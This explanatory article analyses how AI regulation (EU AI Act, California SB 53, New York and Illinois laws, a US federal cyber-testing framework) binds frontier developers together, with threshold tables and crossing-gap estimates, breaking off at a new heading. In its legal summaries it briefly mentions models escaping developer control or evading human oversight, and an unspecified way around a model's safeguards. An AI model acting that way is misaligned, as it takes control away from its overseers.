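# Correlated regulatory exposure among frontier AI developers

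## What correlated regulatory exposure is

Correlated regulatory exposure is the tendency of regulation to bind, delay or restrict competing companies at the same time. The idea is fairly relevant to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies build the most capable models and many rules cover only models above a set size or capability.

Two American measures show the difference between a rule of that kind and an action against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not apply to any other company's models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department's role to reporters. Anthropic complied by switching both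 models off for every customer, and the department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a threshold instead of naming companies. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to anyone who trains a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a developer that crosses that threshold next year will have the same kind of duties as those already above it.

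A restriction on one company becomes a shared restriction when officials apply the same standard to rivals with similar models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) traces the June order to a narrow method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and argues that applying that standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic is an interested party, since the claim concerns its own case.

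### Who the frontier developers are

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. This group has no fixed boundary. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) calls "frontier" a moving label, which European and American legislators have tied to amounts of computing.

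Five American companies appear on almost every 2026 list of frontier AI developers: Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on developers' safety practices from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, adds Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France. That list is somewhat wider than the strict frontier. The institute considered April 2026 leaderboard rankings and continued investment, but it also wanted at least one company from each of three continents, and it kept DeepSeek although the company then had no model in the top ten. The same five American companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the joint safety commitment that the White House sought in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

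It is less certain how many companies a particular law covers. The think tank Brookings puts the number under SB 53 at five to eight. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, counts only two, OpenAI and xAI, because it relies on outside estimates of how much computing each model took. That count is too low, because Anthropic has published a compliance framework under SB 53 and describes itself as a frontier developer.

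### What a rule can measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in operations per second, to the car's speed. A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the European Union's is 10^25.

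Legislators use compute because it correlates with ability and developers can estimate it before training starts. Researchers have found fairly smooth "scaling laws" that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting unseen data. The link between compute and practical abilities is less smooth. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. According to the law-journal article, however, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong.

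Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. The same article cites research in which better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10^26 model three years later with about a sixteenth of the operations, well below California's threshold. The article concludes that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. It also notes that people disagree about what to count: most estimates include only the final run of pre-training (the long first phase, on broad data), whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning.

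A capability evaluation measures a model's abilities directly, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A capability threshold is a level on such a test. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 takes this approach. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), it directs agencies, with the National Security Agency in the lead, to build a classified set of cyber tests and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", with the agency's director making the final determination. Developers also set their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that companies commit to testing for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, and to tightening security and safeguards as a model approaches a threshold. A developer can plan for a compute threshold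 a year ahead, but it learns whether a model has passed a capability threshold only after someone tests the model.

Officials can also target a class of models that share a purpose or level of ability. The class may be very broad, like the "general-purpose AI models" of European law, or narrow. Anthropic described Fable 5 at its release as part of a new "Mythos-class" tier, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A rule for that tier would apply to any rival whose model matched Mythos in ability, however much compute the rival had used.

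### Training, internal use and release

A rule may apply to a model at one stage and not at others. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. During internal use, the company's own staff use the model, often to write code or do research, and this may go on for months before any customer sees it. At release, people outside the company gain access.

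SB 53 applies to the earlier stages. The law firm Steptoe notes that it covers developers who are still training a model above the threshold. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025), larger developers must also manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The June executive order applies to the step before release. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it sets up early government access to new models but leaves developers free to release them.

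How far developers share exposure depends partly on which stage of development a rule covers. If two developers train large models in the same season but release them six months apart, a rule on training affects both at once, while a rule on release affects one before the other. A developer whose release is on hold can usually keep using the model in-house.

Exposure also depends on how a model is released. Most leading American models run on servers the developer controls, which is why Anthropic could withdraw two of them so abruptly. When a developer releases open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. An order to suspend access would have little effect on copies already downloaded.

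### Correlated and firm-specific exposure

Firm-specific exposure is regulatory action that reaches one developer and leaves its rivals free. Exposure is correlated when a restriction on one developer makes a restriction on another in the same period more likely. In the notation of probability, if A is the event that regulators restrict one company this year and B the event that they restrict its rival, exposure is positively correlated when

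P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance in a given year that regulators will halt its newest model. If the five risks are independent, the chance that all five halt in the same year is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, while the chance that at least one halts is about 41 per cent. If a single decision settles all five cases, both figures are 10 per cent. Each developer's own risk is the same in both scenarios, but under a single decision any halt leaves none of the five newest models available.

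How correlated two companies are in this sense depends on the length of the period. Two companies that face the same restriction five months apart will look closely correlated over a year but uncorrelated over any one month. The monthly measure is more useful to a customer who needs a replacement model within days.

### Three routes to correlation

The simplest source of correlated exposure is a single rule that applies to every developer above the same threshold. When SB 53 took effect, it applied at once to every developer above 10^26 operations, including those that had passed that threshold long before. If California changed how it counts compute, the change would also apply to all of them. Governments widen the effect by copying each other's rules. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). CSIS traces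 the compute threshold in most state bills to a 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, and says the various frameworks are similar because largely the same companies and experts advised on all of them.

The second route to correlated exposure is that developers reach a shared trigger at about the same time. If one developer is far ahead, the rule applies only to that developer until the others reach the trigger too. The crossing gap, the time between the first developer's crossing and a later one's, depends on how far apart they are and how fast they are growing. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. If two developers both keep to that pace, one that uses half as much compute as the other will cross any given compute threshold five to six months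 later, and one that uses a tenth as much will cross it about 17 to 20 months later.

Even without a general rule, companies with similar models can face correlated exposure, because officials who decide case by case are likely to treat those models alike. The June order initially targeted only Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The arithmetic above does not establish how close the leading companies are, which is an empirical question.

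In the third route, an accident at one company leads to new rules for all of them. This can happen even if no threshold was set beforehand and the other developers have changed nothing they do. The nearest recent case involved an alarming ability rather than an accident. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted set of organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, and the director of the National Economic Council spoke publicly of a possible executive order. A federal testing centre also signed evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A&O Shearman attributes the change of mood partly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order issued in June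 was voluntary for developers. This was a mild case, but a real disaster could be expected to move policy in the same direction, presumably with more pressure for binding rules.

Developers get more warning from some routes than from others. A developer can read a statutory threshold and roughly estimate when its rivals will cross it. It is much less likely to foresee a rival's accident, and it may be unable to prevent one.

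### Unequal burdens and concentrated markets

Developers with correlated exposure can still bear unequal burdens, so a rule that affects all of them at once can change their competitive positions. SB 53 sets two levels of duty. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the most significant obligations, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A start-up and a large company could therefore cross 10^26 operations on the same day and have quite different duties. Burdens also vary among the large companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that the five big American developers had published safety frameworks by mid-2026, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not yet published full ones. A duty to publish would require little extra work from the first group. A month's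 delay in releasing a model would probably hurt Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models, more than Google, which also has advertising revenue.

Market concentration does not by itself imply correlated regulatory exposure. CSIS observes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and capital to stay at the frontier, but those firms need not share a regulator. If one American and one Chinese firm supplied the whole market, concentration would be extreme, yet an American rule that stopped the first might leave the second free to continue. The second firm would then be an uncovered developer, meaning one outside a rule's reach because of its country, size, release method or refusal to take part.

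More suppliers would not necessarily weaken the correlation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If dozens of companies made them, the market would be far less concentrated than it is now, but a rule that applies to models above 10^26 operations would still bind all of those companies within its jurisdiction.

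### What depends on it

The strength of the correlation affects both competition and cooperation between developers. A restriction that slows all the leading developers together may remove their fear of falling behind, or it may mostly help developers it doesn't cover catch up. Companies that may all face restrictions after one company's accident have a reason to share safety knowledge and monitor one another, but they have much the same reason to join forces against the rules.

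Correlated exposure makes a second supplier less useful to customers as a backup. A hospital or bank that keeps a contract with OpenAI in case Anthropic's models become unavailable is well protected against an order like that of June 2026, but not against a rule that applies to both companies. Exposure may also affect release, depending on whether a small increase in compute or measured ability can push a model over a threshold that restricts it to approved users instead of leaving it open to everyone, and whether developers respond by stopping just below that threshold.

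## The thresholds in force and whom they cover

As of December 2026, the two compute thresholds that matter most to frontier developers are the European Union's, at 10^25 operations, and California's, at 10^26. New York and Illinois have passed laws that use California's figure and take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government also has a capability threshold, but it is secret and belongs to a formally voluntary programme.

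| Rule | What brings a model into scope | Who decides | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Developer notifies; European Commission can designate a model or accept an objection | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
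| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Developer | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
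| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Developer | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Federal order of 2 June 2026 | Results on classified cyber tests | Director of the National Security Agency | None; a developer may give the government up to 30 days' early access | Framework finished in August 2026 | None |

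### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the lower tier starts at 10^23 operations. The company that puts such a model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which European Commission guidelines (2025) describe as risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

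The underlying legal test for the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute above 10^25 creates a presumption that they do. The provider can contest this under Article 52 of the Act by arguing in its notification that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex that include the model's size and number of users. A developer therefore can't be sure of avoiding the upper tier just by keeping its training compute low.

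Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the threshold or when they expect it to, PPC Land reported. They must include the estimated compute and explain how they calculated it. Because developers plan their compute budgets before large training runs, the duty to notify can arise well before a model is finished.

Upper-tier providers have four further duties, which CSIS lists as model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The Act words them broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable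 experts. Meta declined to sign the code, according to PPC Land. It still has the four duties but must show compliance by other means.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the Commission. A provider that released a model in July 2025 therefore had two years' grace, while a very similar competitor that released one in mid-August had none.

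Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine these providers from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves take effect. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It would use these powers against one provider at a time, so even a duty that all the leading developers share could create exposure specific to one firm. A recall would spread to rivals only if their models had the same fault. The Commission's guidelines on who is covered aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

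### California

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

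The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that every developer above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have had the reporting duties since 1 January 2026, so CSIS is mistaken in treating the revenue figure as a condition of being covered at all and in giving January 2027 as the starting date.

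The compute total includes fine-tuning and other later modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line and trivial for Google. The 10^26 threshold is hard to change quickly because the California Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the Legislature must then adopt.

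### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Many published comparisons still describe the earlier text. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of SB 53, for example, lists three New York provisions that the amendment repealed: fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, a test based on $100 million in compute spending, and a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

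The current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is much closer to California's. It uses the same compute threshold and defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. If two companies above the compute threshold first pass $500 million in annual revenue in 2026, one in March and the other in November, both therefore enter this upper tier on 1 January 2027.

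New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the Act, including rules for additional reporting. But the Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

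The Act's most distinctive provision is a form of registration. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement at least every two years. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Developers don't have to pass a safety test before filing, so registration isn't a licence in the usual sense. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which should settle part of the disagreement over how many companies these laws cover. Registered developers share the cost of running the scheme, so each one pays less when a rival crosses the threshold.

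Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as built on the same core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the compute and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk, as well as New York's disclosure statement and schedule of fines. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, not the 15 days that CSIS reports.

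Illinois has added an annual audit. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included annual audits and a 72-hour reporting deadline. California lawmakers dropped both requirements from SB 53, but Illinois had made both law by 2026.

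The New York and Illinois laws require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but their main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer above that threshold, such as a start-up with $100 million in revenue, would have these duties but face no stated fine for neglecting them.

Because the definitions match, the New York and Illinois laws mostly add duties for developers that California already covers. Suppose that in 2027 a large developer learns on a Monday morning that it has lost control of a model and someone has been hurt. It must report the incident by Thursday morning to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Unless there is imminent danger, it has until at least the following week to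 tell California. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Under the New York and Illinois texts, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

None of the three laws gives an official the power to hold back a model for being too capable. Their compute thresholds make the leading developers publish, report and submit to audits at the same time. This takes staff time and exposes the developers to fines, but doesn't by itself delay a release. A delay affecting several developers at once is more likely to come from the EU's power to restrict models or from the US federal government.

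### The federal capability threshold

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the classified tests that define a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably fall outside the definition.

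The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Public release comes after this trusted-partner stage, and the order sets no limit on how long the stage may last.

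Participating developers have little procedural protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's response and provides for sharing test results only "as appropriate". Because the record is classified and no standard is defined, a developer has limited means of challenging a designation. It would also find it hard to tell whether the government had treated a rival's similar model the same way. With a compute threshold, anyone can at least compare a published estimate of training compute with 10^26.

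The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials previewed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some attendees felt they had received little guidance on how it would work, and that an AI policy director at a think tank had filed a freedom-of-information request for a copy. The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things still unclear.

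Little is known about the policy's scope, and most of it comes from anonymous sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three people familiar with the policy, report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it focuses on the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't apply to open-weight models. Mitchell's sources confirmed the exemption but added that officials were considering extending the policy to open-weight models. Unless that changes, developers of such models, including Nvidia and several Chinese companies, are uncovered developers for the purposes of this framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If the exemption ends, they will therefore know less than their larger rivals about the rules they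 have to meet.

Whether the programme is voluntary in practice is disputed. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing exists nonetheless. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limit. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

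The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, and Conner wrote both its article and the October one, so the two articles count as one opinion. OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence because it confirms that the government asked and the company complied. However, both episodes happened before the framework was complete. They show that the government has leverage over developers, but not how it uses the classified threshold.

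### South Korea and pending bills

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes risk-management duties on the developers of very large systems. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, used the same number.

The US Congress had not enacted a comparable law by August 2026. A bipartisan discussion draft from early June would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If the final version covered the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, every large developer would be freed from those states' requirements on the same day. The Center for American Progress cites two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address questions such as when the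 government may restrict a model.

Two state bills show how the choice of measure changes who is covered. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows California's criteria, according to CSIS. Michigan H.B. 4668, which isn't close to passing, uses spending thresholds instead. It would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. CSIS suggests that such criteria are aimed at companies like DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only about $6 million.

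### Which developers each rule binds

The European threshold covers far more models than the American ones. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked about 18 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Three of them (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) also exceeded California's threshold of 10^26. Both counts are probably too low, since developers often don't disclose their compute. At the pace training compute grew until 2024, a developer reaches the European threshold about a year and a half before the American ones.

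SB 53 clearly covers OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Models above its 10^26 threshold also exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the EU's upper tier covers all three companies if they offer those models in Europe. The evidence for Google and Meta is indirect. Brookings' count leaves room for at least two more companies, and Google and Meta are the obvious candidates.

| Developer | EU upper tier (10^25) | California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 (10^26) | Federal framework |
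|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with the duties of a large developer | In reported scope; attended the preview |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with the duties of a large developer | In reported scope; attended the preview |
| xAI | Yes | Yes; large if its revenue matches its projections | Probably in scope |
| Google | Almost certainly | Very likely, with the duties of a large developer | Probably in scope; attended the preview |
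| Meta | Very likely | Likely, with the duties of a large developer | Unclear; open-weight models reportedly exempt |
| Mistral | For any model above 10^25 or designated | No model above 10^26 on public estimates | Probably not; reported focus is on American developers |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | For any such model offered in the EU | No model above 10^26 on public estimates | No; open-weight models reportedly exempt |

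The laws don't exempt companies for being foreign. New York's Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a Chinese developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it there would have the same duties as OpenAI, but collecting a fine from it would be harder. In the EU, companies that modify somebody else's model can also have their own, lighter duties.

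For now, the rules overlap on a small group of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google are subject to the EU's upper tier and California's law. Two more state laws will apply to them in January 2027, and the federal framework seems to have been written for them. Mistral and the Chinese developers may have to meet the European rules, but based on public estimates of their training compute, they have no comparable duties in the United States.

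## How closely the leading developers cross thresholds together

The rules now in force cover the same few companies partly because those companies had already passed the thresholds when the rules took effect. A new threshold set above today's models would apply to each developer separately, when its training runs or its models' abilities reached that level. The closer together in time the developers cross the threshold, the more correlated their exposure is.

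### The crossing gap

Suppose one developer's largest training run is r times another's, and the largest runs of both grow by a factor of g each year. When the leader reaches a threshold T, the follower's largest run is T/r. The follower still has to grow r-fold, which takes t years, where g^t = r. Taking logarithms gives

crossing gap in years = ln(r) / ln(g).

The time between two developers crossing a compute threshold does not depend on the threshold, T. The gap would be the same at 10^25 operations as at 10^27 if the ratio of their compute, r, and its annual growth factor, g, stayed constant. With g = 4.5, a twofold difference in compute gives a gap of about 5.5 months, and a threefold difference gives about 9 months.

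The latest estimate of g is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, a twofold difference in compute corresponds to a gap of about 5 months, and a threefold difference to about 8. Across the whole range, the gap for a twofold difference is between 4.6 and 6 months.

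Growth in training compute may slow soon, which would widen the gaps. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects this to stop around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Without it, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a twofold difference in compute would give a gap of 6.5 months.

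Finding r is harder because developers seldom disclose the size of their training runs. A rough substitute is the total computing capacity each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this capacity for December 2025 in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column below applies the formula to those estimates, assuming that each developer's largest run is proportional to its capacity and that runs grow fivefold a year.

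| Developer | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | OpenAI's capacity relative to it | Implied gap behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.0 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.1 | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.5 | 3 months |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 1.8 | 4 months |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 2.8 | 8 months |

The order in the table is uncertain, since Google DeepMind's range of 1.0 to 2.5 million means it may have been ahead of OpenAI. More importantly, developers may not cross thresholds in that order, because they divide their capacity between training, research and serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for its users. A developer with fewer customers can put more of its chips into one large run, which may be why xAI, last in the table, was the first known developer to pass 10^26 operations.

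The ratio also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their capacity followed the same trends, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in spring 2027. When growth rates differ, the formula should use the follower's rate and the value of r on the day the leader crosses the threshold.

A gap of a few months between two developers crossing a threshold matters much more for a short restriction than for a permanent duty. If a restriction lasts D months and the gap is G months, the two developers' restrictions overlap for D − G months, or not at all if G is greater than D. With a gap of five months, a permanent duty to publish safety reports binds both developers from the sixth month onwards. But if each developer had to hold back its first model above the threshold for a 30-day review, the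 second review would start about four months after the first ended.

### Crossings of the existing compute thresholds

The leading developers crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations fairly far apart. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI crossed it with GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic followed a year later with Claude 3 Opus, and Meta in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months after OpenAI. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases more than eightfold in 16 months. These gaps had little effect on when the EU's duties began to apply to each company, because all three had crossed the threshold before the duties took effect in August 2025.

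At 10^26 the dates are much less certain. The first model known to cross was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that month. One of Epoch AI's lists puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold, but CSIS, which also relied on Epoch's data, counts it as above. If GPT-4.5 was above the threshold, OpenAI crossed within weeks of xAI. If it wasn't, OpenAI probably crossed no earlier than the second half of 2025, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used 6.6 × 10^25.

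Anthropic's crossing is also hard to date. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison reported that the company had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, released two months later, but labels the figure speculative. If it is right, Anthropic crossed about three months after xAI.

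These estimates are too imprecise to measure gaps of a few months. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of that size moves the estimated crossing date by about six months, which is as long as most of the gaps being measured.

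Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to confidentiality. The list would show which models are in the EU's upper tier, but not when a developer passed 10^26.

### Forecasts of how many models will be covered

If many models are close to the largest one in compute, several will cross a new threshold soon after the first one does. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many such models there will be. They start with the computing capacity available for AI worldwide, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of two annual growth rates: an outside forecast of 3.4-fold, and the 6.3-fold growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. They give the outside forecast three times as much weight and acknowledge that this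 choice is subjective.

They then assume that training publicly released models takes 40 per cent of this capacity in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

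| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models near the frontier grows much less. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release between 6 and 35 models a year that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, with a median of 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028. If the compute of the largest run grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap is about 17 months. For models within a factor of about three, or roughly nine months, of the largest run, the median is six to eight a year. These are counts of models, so five or six developers could account for 15 of them.

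Kumar and Manning's check on their method is fairly weak. Their forecast ranges contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Later counts are a better test, and they are roughly on course for the end-2025 forecast. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26, plus 22 more that might be above 10^25.

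Later counts don't settle the matter. In May 2026, CSIS cited an Epoch AI count of about 18 models above the EU's threshold, but an earlier Epoch list had 33, so the total depends on how much evidence a model needs to be included. Eight of those 33 have no numerical compute estimate. Epoch gives no compute figure for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

In May 2025, Epoch AI separately forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Its low and high scenarios give about 10 and 80. In the low scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest training runs, and just three models a year, the historical median, come within a factor of ten of the largest. If investment became that concentrated, the other developers would fall far behind, and a new threshold might bind only one company for a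 year or more. The capacity estimates for December 2025 suggest less concentration, since all five developers were within a factor of three of one another.

### Gaps in capability

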